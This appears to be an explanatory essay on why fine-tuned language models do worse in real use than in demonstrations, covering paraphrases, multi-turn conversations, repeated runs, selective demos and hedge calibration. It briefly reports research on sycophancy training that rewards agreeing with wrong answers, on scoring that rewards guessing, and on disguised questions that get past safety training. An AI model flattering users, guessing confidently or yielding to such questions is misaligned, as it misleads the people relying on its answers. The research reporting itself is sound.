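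Kaplan calls these findings exploratory because he had not planned the comparisons in advance. With 35 requests, the test reliably detects only drops of about 20 points or more, so the sizes are rough. The same harmless training also made Qwen more likely to use up its token allowance before answering when reasoning was on. This happened at least once on 30% of the test questions with the fine-tuned model, and almost never with the original.

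A natural explanation is that every training example shows the model answering a request rather than declining it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* that the layout of the answers also matters. They fine-tuned three models on harmless medical data, then repeated the training after another model had rewritten the answers as itemised lists without changing the meaning.

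| Unsafe answers to harmful questions | Before fine-tuning | Original medical answers | Reformatted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 4.4% | 15.3% | 4.5% |
| Mistral | 16.0% | 41.2% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2 | 4.1% | 11.1% | 6.3% |

Neither version of the data contained refusals, yet fine-tuning on the reformatted answers did almost no damage to Llama-3's safety, though reformatting helped Mistral much less. It also protected Llama-3 less against questions disguised to get past its safety training. Unsafe answers to those questions rose from 36.7% to 95.8% with the original data and to 70.3% with the reformatted data. Li and colleagues suggest that models keep their safety training better when the new answers are in a format similar to the one used in that training. A team therefore can't tell from the subject of its data alone whether a model will keep refusing unsafe requests.

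### What reduces the damage

Mixing some of the model's earlier training data into the new data makes the loss depend on the old tasks again. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that this greatly reduces forgetting in both base and instruction-tuned models, and Ouyang and colleagues used the same remedy for InstructGPT. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) calls it the most effective remedy but notes that the original data are rarely available. A company can have the model generate substitutes, but these take work to produce and filter, and they protect only the skills they cover.

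Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. This limits what training can change, but refusals still weakened in the experiments by Kaplan and by Li and colleagues, which used LoRA. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* found similar forgetting with and without LoRA. LoRA is a reasonable way to save computing costs, but the model still needs to be tested on old tasks.

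Lowering the learning rate has the best-measured benefit. It preserved more than nine points of accuracy on other tasks while losing one question in 97 on the new task, though *Forgetting in Language Models* notes that low learning rates can require many more training steps. Chen and colleagues tested another remedy, having the model write new answers at the start of each pass and train only on the correct ones. This matched or beat ordinary SFT on the new task with little or no forgetting. Using answers the model had written once, before training began, did not work nearly as well.

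Some fine-tuning improves performance on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Kumar and colleagues got the best average accuracy on familiar images (85.7%) and unfamiliar ones (68.9%) by training the head first and then the whole network. In the invented example above, the multiplier would already be 5 when full fine-tuning began, so no error would remain to distort the feature. Fine-tuning on varied instructions can also help language models with tasks they have not seen, as InstructGPT's results on new customers' prompts suggest. Liang and colleagues also cite a study by Chu's team (2025) in which the inputs changed but the rules of the task stayed the same. Starting from the same model, SFT on correct expert answers lowered accuracy on the changed inputs, while RL raised it.

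## How real use differs from a prepared demonstration

Even if fine-tuning left every old skill intact, the web shop's assistant would face situations after launch that its twenty test prompts did not cover. Customers phrase the same question in different ways, mention important facts late, and sometimes misread the reply. The assistant also has to answer thousands of questions, and nobody picks out its best answers before customers see them.

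### The same question in other words

One customer might ask whether she can return a coat after forty days, while another asks whether day forty is too late to send a coat back. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often such a change of wording turns a right answer into a wrong one in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite questions from four public tests, then discarded versions that were too similar to the original or that automatic checks flagged as changing its meaning. The 13 models answered with random word choice switched off, so different answers to the same question came from its wording, not chance.

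The table shows results on TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite a common misconception.

| Correct answers | Original wording | Average over paraphrases | At least one paraphrase | All paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 55.8% | 72.2% | 40.2% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 65.2% | 61.3% | 75.5% | 44.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B, reasoning first | 81.8% | 80.3% | 87.6% | 69.8% |
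| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | 28.8% | 47.8% | 15.3% |

GPT-4.1's average fell by only 2.6 points, yet on 27% of the questions it was right with some paraphrases and wrong with others. The average changed little because gains on some questions partly offset losses on others. When each question is scored by its most common result across paraphrases, GPT-4.1 loses 5.8% of the questions it had got right and gains 13.5% of those it had got wrong. The losses lower its score by 4.4 points and the gains raise it by 3.2, for a net loss of about one point.

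Wording therefore adds little to the input gap, which compares averages. It mostly determines which customers get the wrong answer. But someone preparing a demonstration can also reword each question until the answer is right, which improves the result without improving the model. GPT-4.1 could then score 85.7% in the demonstration, while users who phrase the questions in their own way would get 73.7%.

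The last two columns depend on the number of paraphrases, since each one is another chance to fail or succeed. They also depend on the quality of the paraphrases. Human annotators agreed that 92–98% of a sample of pairs asked exactly the same thing, so a few failures may be correct answers to a slightly different question. Reasoning may help less than it appears to in the table, because Qwen's results cover 275 questions with reasoning and 388 without it.

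Faghih and colleagues also had models restate a question in several ways before answering it. On short factual questions, six of seven models then gave more correct answers. A shop would not want the change in GPT-3.5, though. Its share of correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer much less often.

Newer models have the same weakness in a milder form. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote nine variants of each of the 541 prompts in IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, such as "at least 400 words". Three variants only rephrased the prompt, three added a compatible instruction, and three changed a detail, for example by asking for around 450 words instead. Their measure, reliable@10, counts an original prompt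 and its nine variants as a success only if the model satisfies all ten.

| | Original prompt | Original and three rephrasings | All ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | 61.6% | 48.4% | 27.9% |

GPT-5's score fell 5.5 points when the prompts were only rephrased. Much of the remaining drop comes from variants that change the task, so the last column doesn't measure sensitivity to wording alone. If GPT-5 had failed each prompt independently 4.1% of the time, it would have satisfied all ten in only 66% of the groups. It did better because its failures clustered in certain groups. The test checks only format, so an essay of the right length would pass even if it were full of invented facts.

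Model rankings can also change. Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th of 26 open models on the original prompts and 7th on reliable@10. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) found that, among ten small models, size was a poor guide to how much accuracy varied between versions of a prompt. Across four versions of a prompt for judging whether a text is positive or negative, Phi-4-mini's accuracy varied by 8 points and Mistral-7B's by 50, although Phi-4-mini is the smaller model, with 3.8 billion parameters.

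A scoring fault can also look like unreliability. In one study, the scoring program read only the first character of each answer, so when a prompt asked five models to reason before choosing, their average accuracy on a science test seemed to fall from 79.6% to 14.2%. Searching the same answers for the final choice raised the measured average to 75.5%.

### Facts that arrive over several messages

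A demonstration prompt usually contains everything the model needs. Real customers often begin with "I'd like to return something" and mention only later that the item was on sale, that they live in Norway, and that it arrived forty days ago.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) isolated this difference in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting instructions from existing tests into pieces. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he can build 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives his speed, his target and the melting rate in later messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. The researchers ran 15 models on about 600 instructions, ten times each, which produced more than 200,000 conversations.

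| Average score | Python code | Database queries | Software commands | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, one message | 96.6 | 93.0 | 94.7 | 91.7 |
| GPT-4.1, several messages | 72.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one message | 97.4 | 97.3 | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, several messages | 68.1 | 43.8 | 36.3 | 64.3 |

Across all models and six kinds of task, scores fell by 39% when instructions were split over several messages instead of given in one. Models that received all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list, kept 95.1% of their original performance, so lost information does not explain the drop. Splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to lower scores.

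Splitting an instruction across several messages mainly made results less consistent. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared a good run (the 90th percentile of the ten scores) with a bad one (the 10th percentile). Splitting lowered the good runs' scores by 16% but more than doubled the gap between good and bad runs, to about 50 points. With a single message, setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness in word choice, cut GPT-4o's gap from 17.8 to 2.8 points. With several messages, the gap stayed at around 30 points, probably because a small difference in an early reply changes everything that follows.

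The models tended to offer a complete solution before they had all the facts, making assumptions about the rest. When the missing facts arrived, they revised their earlier attempt and kept some of its mistakes. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. Repeating all the earlier facts in each new message raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it scored when it received all the facts at the start.

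The simulation was in some ways easier for models than real use. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), the conference version, explains that a model could answer after every message and received credit for its best attempt. A customer may act on the first answer and never see the best one. The simulated user also always had all the facts and revealed them if the conversation went on long enough. However, the simulated user gave out one fact per message, which is more gradual than many real requests.

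Newer models have improved only a little. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the drop in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks.

Other research teams have found similar losses under different conditions:

- Users who change their minds. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports relative drops of up to about 30% from single-message accuracy. On a test of real software repairs, GPT-5.1 often used up its allowance of 100 tool calls.
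- Requirements that accumulate. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models changed a program over eight messages. Depending on the model, 40–73% of the tasks lost behaviour that had been correct earlier, and later messages rarely restored it.
- Models that look up documents. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that retrieval improved answers but did not remove the drop, and the best retrieval method for single questions lost the most. A shop that gives its assistant the returns policy therefore still needs to test whole conversations.

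*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on later ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. This is weaker evidence that conversation itself lowers scores than the results from Laban's team, which used the same task in both conditions, because follow-ups are different questions and may be harder.

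### Whether the drop can be trained away

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes Laban's explanation. It attributes the drop to a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and argues that larger models or better training alone cannot remove the mismatch, because an incomplete message is ambiguous. It proposes a separate component that uses past interactions to rewrite the user's messages as one explicit instruction, which reduced the drop considerably.

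The argument from ambiguity holds for the first message, because no model can use the fact that the customer lives in Norway before she mentions it. But by the last message in Laban's conversations the ambiguity is gone, and the same models do well when they receive the same facts as a list. The remaining problem is that the models answer too early and then stick to that answer, which training could change.

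Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, provide direct evidence that better training can close the gap between a model's performance on an instruction split across messages and on the same instruction given in one. They trained only small models, of 3 to 14 billion parameters, to respond to a split instruction as they would to the complete one. The teacher was the same model given all the facts in a single message, so the method needed no stronger model. After training, the models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance and kept most of their other abilities.

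### Members of the public with a medical question

Simulated users say what the experiment requires. Bean, Payne and colleagues used real people instead in a 2026 randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 participants in the UK descriptions of everyday medical situations, drawn from a set of ten. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

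| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using a model | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

Participants with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. For naming conditions, the scores of the model alone and of participants using a model differed by about 60 points.

Several problems kept the models' knowledge from fully informing participants' decisions. Participants left out symptoms because they did not know which ones mattered, and models sometimes misread what participants had written. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their final answer. In one case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

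The input gap is only part of the difference between a demonstration and real use, because it measures how often the model's answers are correct. Bean and colleagues scored the decision a person made after reading the answers. A correct list of five possible conditions is of little use to someone who picks the wrong one. Their simulated patients did not predict these failures, which suggests that a company cannot use conversations between two models in place of tests on human users.

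The participants were acting out symptoms from a description. Someone in real pain might describe them better, or be too frightened to describe them well. The three models are from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions. But the result came from how people and models communicate, so giving a model more medical knowledge would not necessarily fix the problem.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

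The all-runs success rate, pass^k, has a similar name to pass@k, which is the chance of at least one success in k runs. If a single run succeeds on a task with probability c, and runs are independent, pass^k is c^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − c)^k. Developers average either measure over all tasks. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, so whether a model looks better or worse with more runs depends on which measure its developer chose. The table shows three models with the same average success rate.

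| Success rate in a single run | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | almost 100% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, never on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

For the middle row, 0.8^8 is about 0.17, and the mean of 1 and 0.17 is about 58%. The shop could not tell these models apart from the average alone, though they would cause different problems. The last model is the easiest to manage, because the shop can find the task it always fails and give that task to a person.

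The right measure depends on whether failures are caught before they reach the user. If a coding assistant writes eight programs and a good set of tests rejects the faulty ones, the user needs only one success, so pass@8, the chance that at least one of the eight works, is a fair measure. A support assistant's answers reach customers without such a check. If eight people ask about the same return deadline, the better measure is pass^8, the chance that all of them get the right answer.

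Li, Ko and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5% of tasks on one run and 47.5% on all twenty runs. If every task had a 66.5% chance of success, the model would complete only about 0.03% of them twenty times in a row, so its failures were concentrated in the tasks it did not always complete. Assuming that the 66.5% is an average over the same runs, its success rate on those tasks was about 36%. A demonstration that used only the tasks it always completed could succeed every time without showing how often it fails on the rest.

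METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how a model's success rate declines as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which it succeeds half the time. In May 2026 METR estimated this at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, less than a fifth as long.

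The 16-hour figure is a lower bound, since METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. The 80% horizon describes average success on tasks of a given length, so it is not a pass^k score and doesn't show whether the same tasks fail each time. An 80% success rate is also modest for production, since one attempt in five still fails. A company that needs 99% would have to look at much shorter tasks.

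### Choosing prompts, runs and model variants

All these differences make it easier to select favourable material for a demonstration, often without intent to deceive. Suppose the web shop's team writes forty prompts, tries them out, and keeps the twenty that best show what the assistant can do. A model that is right 84% of the time will answer about 34 of the forty correctly, so the team can fill the demonstration with correct answers. This selection raises C_demo and so widens the input gap. Using a random sample of customers' messages instead would avoid this selection.

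Picking the best run has a stronger effect. A model that succeeds on 70% of runs has a 97% chance of at least one success in three, so a team that records three runs and shows the best one is in effect reporting pass@3. None of the three gaps includes this error, because the demonstration score A averages over all the answers a model might give, while the audience sees only the chosen one.

Choosing the highest-scoring variant of a model adds a further bias, even when the team tests each variant fairly. Suppose ten fine-tuned variants each answer 84% of prompts correctly. On a test of 100 prompts, chance typically moves each score by about 3.7 points. If the variants' errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be around 90% on average, although the variant that earned it is no better than the others. The team can correct this by testing that variant again on new prompts.

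A model's advertised score can mislead the public if it comes from a different variant than the one released, as happened with Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta advertised a score of 1417 for its Maverick model on LMArena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. That score ranked second, but it belonged to an "experimental chat version" that differed from the model people could download. Meta mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this variant to appeal to voters. LMArena also changed its rules. When it added the version Meta had released, that version ranked 32nd.

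*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh, Nan and colleagues, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the launch. A company that can test many variants and publish only the best result benefits from chance, just as the shop with ten versions does. LMArena disputed several of the paper's claims.

However, chance is probably not the main explanation for a drop of thirty places. Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation, and that kind of change scores well with arena voters because they like formatting. The case is good evidence that fine-tuning can raise a public score that the released product does not match. The votes don't measure accuracy, because people chose the answers they preferred and nobody checked whether the winning answers were right.

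### Which of these differences fine-tuning widens

The clearest evidence that fine-tuning can widen the performance gap between prepared and real inputs comes from the Oxford experiment on warmth, where fine-tuning added more errors when users were sad, though not in every model. When prompts are reworded, the effect of fine-tuning depends on the training data. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and its reliable@10 score declined slightly. When they trained it on variants of IFEval prompts, the score rose steadily and passed 45% after 200 steps. They had removed only exact duplicates of the test prompts, so part of that gain may come from training on nearly identical prompts.

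The losses in conversation occur in every model Laban and colleagues tested, from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Preference training plausibly contributes, since a judge who sees only one exchange may prefer a complete answer over a question about what is missing. But they did not compare any model with its own earlier version, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning caused the habit. *Found in Conversation* shows only that fine-tuning can reduce it.

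Bean and colleagues also used existing models and did not vary their training. The repetition gap appears in any model, fine-tuned or not, that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on the same task, though fine-tuning may widen or narrow it. Selection can also make any model look better than it is, but fine-tuning makes new variants easy to produce, which gives a team more candidates to choose from and a higher best score to show.

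## When caveats and hedges mislead about reliability

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning that makes the customer check it. Such warnings help only if they appear mainly where the model is wrong. A fine-tuned assistant can add warnings to almost everything it writes, which makes it sound careful but doesn't help customers tell which answers need checking.

### Hedges, boilerplate caveats and conditions

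Suppose the web shop's customer asks whether she can return a coat after forty days. The assistant could add any of these to its reply:

- a hedge, which marks a particular claim as uncertain: "I think the return period is 60 days, but I'm not sure."
- a boilerplate caveat, which appears whether or not the answer is doubtful: "This assistant can make mistakes, so please check our website."
- a condition, which adds content: "You can return the coat only if you haven't worn it."

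The condition is a claim about the shop's rules, so it can be right or wrong. Without it, the answer would be false for everyone who has worn the coat. Removing the hedge would only make the claim about sixty days sound firmer. In medicine, a parent who reads "take this dose only if you are an adult" learns not to give the drug to a child, while "consult a doctor before taking any medicine" is the same advice for every reader.

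Single words don't reliably distinguish hedges from rules. "You may return the coat" gives permission, while "the coat may arrive on Friday" expresses doubt. A program that counts words such as "may" and "if" will therefore mistake some rules for hedges. A team that trains its model to sound more decisive may likewise remove conditions along with hedges and turn correct answers into wrong ones.

### When a hedge is informative

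A hedge is informative if errors are more likely in answers that contain it than in answers that don't:

P(wrong | hedge) > P(wrong | no hedge)

In this invented example, two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 100 wrong.

| Invented figures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a hedge | 200 | 900 |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 80 | 90 |
| **Error rate with a hedge** | **40%** | **10%** |
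| Wrong answers without a hedge | 20 of 800 | 10 of 100 |
| **Error rate without a hedge** | **2.5%** | **10%** |

Model B sounds more careful, but its hedges don't help customers judge which answers are reliable, because the error rate is 10% with or without a hedge.

Model A's hedges are a better guide to which answers are wrong, because it hedged 80% of its wrong answers and only 13% of its right ones, while model B hedged 90% of both. A team that examined only complaints could easily conclude the opposite, since it would see only wrong answers, which model B hedged more often. A twenty-prompt demonstration would contain too few errors to reveal the difference.

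Whether a caveat is informative also depends on which answers the team compares. If the shop's assistant adds a warning to every answer about customs duty and gets those answers wrong more often than others, the warning helps identify its less reliable answers. But it doesn't help a customer decide which of two answers about customs duty to trust, because both have the warning.

### Calibration and expected calibration error

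Calibration is the match between the confidence a model expresses and how often it is right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the usual definition, that a share p of the answers a model gives with confidence p should be correct. The paper distinguishes three signs of confidence, which can conflict: the probabilities a model assigns to its words, the number it can state when asked, and its hedging or declining to answer. Users normally see only the text, not the probabilities.

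The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N answers into groups by confidence and averages the mismatch in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy in group m − average confidence in group m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in group m. To apply this to hedges, someone has to decide how much confidence each wording conveys. Suppose readers take a hedged answer to be 60% likely to be right and an unhedged one 97.5%. These figures match model A's accuracy in each group, so its ECE is zero. Model B is right 90% of the time in both groups, so its ECE is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.075, or about 0.28.

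A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful warnings. If model B wrote "I'm 90% sure" in every answer, its ECE would fall to zero, but customers still wouldn't know which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Model A scores 0.83 and model B scores 0.5, which is no better than chance.

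In real data, too, ECE can improve while AUROC does not. In Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, GPT-4.1 had to pick the puzzle piece that a person had described. It picked the right piece 53% of the time but gave its choices an average probability of 97%. Rescaling the probabilities lowered average confidence to 53%, matching its accuracy, and cut the ECE from 0.44 to 0.16. The AUROC went from 0.64 to 0.62, so the rescaled probabilities were no better at distinguishing the model's errors from its correct answers.

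### How post-training can damage calibration

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, write that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training (the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant). They add that instruction tuning and RLHF then make calibration worse, even when accuracy improves. Their position paper includes no experiments of its own.

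One explanation is that the training targets differ. Suppose a sentence ends in "30 days" in 70% of texts and "60 days" in the rest. In pretraining, a model minimises its loss by giving the two endings probabilities of 70% and 30%. If training instead rewards the better answer, the model gets the most reward by always saying "30 days", so the probability of that ending moves towards 100%. The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this shift but doesn't remove the incentive. Judges also tend to score assertive answers higher, which pushes the model towards more assertive wording.

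Some of the lost information may be recoverable. A 2023 study by Katherine Tian's team, cited by Poelitz and colleagues and by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, found that after RLHF, the confidence a model states when asked can be better calibrated than its word probabilities.

The way tests score answers also encourages guessing. Adam Kalai's team pointed out in 2025 that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. If a model has a chance p of guessing right, a guess scores p points on average and "I don't know" scores none, so guessing raises the expected score even at p = 0.05. On 100 questions where the model has a 25% chance, guessing adds about 25 points to its score but also produces about 75 wrong answers. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else creates the same incentive in training.

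If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses w points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − w(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than w/(1 + w). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if its answer has more than a 75% chance of being right. Kalai's team proposes changing benchmarks so that a confident error loses more points than an admission of ignorance.

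Developers seldom publish the calibration scores that would reveal the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none gave one. They describe the review as illustrative and may have missed isolated cases.

Training a model to be sycophantic might also damage its calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested this by training Qwen3-8B with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it. Confident wording could earn up to half a point more. A control model went through supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the expected calibration error was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the sycophantic model.

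The rise of 0.006 over the original model was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the result doesn't support the word "collapse" in the title. After a statistical correction, the sycophantic model's ECE was 0.042 and the control's 0.037. Sahoo treats this gap as a lasting effect of the reward, but the original model did worse than both, at 0.060.

The experiment isn't good evidence that sycophancy training is harmless, either. It used one model and a short training run, and the model had corrected the planted error in two of three sample prompts before training. It also measured the probabilities of the letters A to D, but part of the reward was for confident wording, which may have increased without changing those probabilities.

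### Whether hedges follow a model's own confidence

A model could use hedges in an unusual way and still be informative, as long as it used them consistently. If it wrote "perhaps" only when it was nearly certain, readers could learn to interpret the word that way. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether models are at least consistent, using 13 models and 11 datasets.

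The researchers told each model to answer briefly and to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. To estimate the model's confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and measured the share of new answers that did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged this confidence over all sentences containing the same expression, such as "I think", and separately over sentences with no hedge.

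If an expression has a stable meaning, the model's average confidence when using it on one set of questions should predict its confidence when using it on another. Depending on the model, the prediction was off by 8 to 16 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset and by 12 to 29 points on questions from a different dataset. GPT-5's error rose from 11 points on the same dataset to 26 on a different one.

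Liu and Cohan also ranked the expressions by confidence in each dataset and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The table gives the results for five of the models.

| Agreement between rankings | With "no hedge" as one of the expressions | Hedges only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
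| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

In four of the five models, much of the agreement came from whether the model hedged at all. A reader can therefore take a hedge from these models as a sign of lower confidence, but should give little weight to the choice between "probably" and "possibly".

The confidence behind an expression also tended to be higher in datasets where the model was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.63 for GPT-5. Customers could therefore learn from easy questions about deliveries that "I think" usually precedes a right answer, then trust the phrase too much when they ask about customs duty.

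These results concern the model's confidence, not its correctness. An assistant that gives the same wrong return period every time counts as fully confident, so this test would not penalize it for leaving out a hedge. However, Liu and Cohan found that wrong answers generally contained expressions that the model used at lower confidence, so the hedges did give some information about correctness.

Part of the difficulty may lie in turning a probability into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models the output of a simulated forecast, such as the risk of a flood. The models had to choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", for the event's likelihood, and another phrase for the forecast's uncertainty. They usually chose the same phrase for the same input, but their phrases did not reliably follow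 the order of the underlying numbers, especially for uncertainty. Supplying the key figures directly did not solve the problem. Most of the models were small, though the set included GPT-5.4.

The subject of the forecast also affected the models' choices. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jackson's team that found models were less likely to put a probability into words when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A model's caution can therefore reflect how alarming a conversation sounds as well as how doubtful the answer is.

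### Asking for hedges and rewriting them

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to hedge when it is unsure. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared giving this instruction with asking the question alone, using three sets of short factual questions. To score the answers, they trained a small model to predict how confident a sentence would sound to people. The table shows the AUROC for three of the models they tested, without and then with the instruction.

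| | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.54 → 0.60 | 0.57 → 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 → 0.56 | 0.63 → 0.68 | 0.68 → 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 → 0.70 | 0.53 → 0.62 | 0.57 → 0.71 |

The instruction improved AUROC and lowered ECE in all nine cases. However, ECE still ranged from 0.19 to 0.63, which is far from good calibration. Some of the AUROC improvement may come from models declining to answer more often, because refusals counted as zero confidence.

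When the researchers asked GPT-5-mini for numerical confidence scores, those scores also distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones much better than its hedges did. Their AUROC was 0.74 on NQ-Open and 0.79 on PopQA.

Tao and colleagues contrast their results with those of Gal Yona's team, which found in 2024 that models' hedges did not match their confidence under any prompt. Both findings can be true because Yona's team compared hedges with the consistency of repeated answers, while Tao and colleagues compared them with whether the answers were correct.

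The scores also reflect more agreement among readers than exists. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings of hedged sentences, then kept only those close to the average of their most careful raters, which left 12,762. This removed careless ratings, but it probably also removed real differences in how people understand the same words.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, replaced the model's choice of hedge with a calculation. The version that worked best has four steps:

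1. The model answers a question 20 times, and another program groups the answers by meaning. The share of answers in the largest group is the confidence signal.
2. A formula that the researchers fitted to answers of known correctness turns this share into an estimated chance of being right.
3. The system looks up the five hedging expressions whose perceived confidence is closest to that estimate.
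4. A second model rewrites the original answer using these expressions.

This reduced the expected calibration error by 45–59% on new questions from the dataset used to fit the formula, and by 30–62% on questions from a different dataset. It also gave better calibration than telling the models to hedge.

An overconfident model can lower its ECE by sounding more doubtful about everything, so a lower ECE doesn't show that the new hedges pick out errors. The formula in the second step also keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't detect errors that the signal misses. If the shop's assistant gives "60 days" in all 20 answers, the system will word the mistake confidently. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its signal, and that generating 20 answers per question takes a lot of computation. They used three language models in place of human readers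 and checked these models against human ratings, but they did not test whether people made better decisions with the rewritten answers.

### How people respond to hedges

In 2024, Sunnie Kim's team compared how people responded to confident answers and to answers that began with words such as "I'm not sure, but". The hedged answers lowered people's confidence in the system and made them agree with it less often. The paper's abstract reports that people's own accuracy improved, which it links to their following fewer wrong answers. Poelitz and colleagues later described the experiment as finding no improvement in accuracy, while Tao and colleagues cited it as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can help.

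Poelitz and colleagues tested more directly whether the placement of hedges matters. They had 210 participants read recordings of the puzzle task from the viewpoint of the person giving instructions, who could not see the model's board. After a move, participants said whether they would accept it or intervene. GPT-4.1 had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time in these puzzles. Different groups of participants saw different versions of its messages.

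| Version of the model's message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges where the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% |

With the original messages, participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Adding hedges to wrong moves cut their acceptance from 57% to 36%, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The researchers could place these hedges only because they already knew which moves were wrong.

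The last row is closer to what a product could do, because the researchers added a hedge whenever the model's own uncertainty passed a fixed threshold. Of the 42 moves hedged this way, 29 (69%) were wrong, but about 64% of all moves in these puzzles were wrong, so the hedges were barely informative. When a right move was hedged, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%. Overall, participants were not significantly better or worse at telling right moves from wrong ones than with the description alone, so the experiment did not show that these hedges help or do harm.

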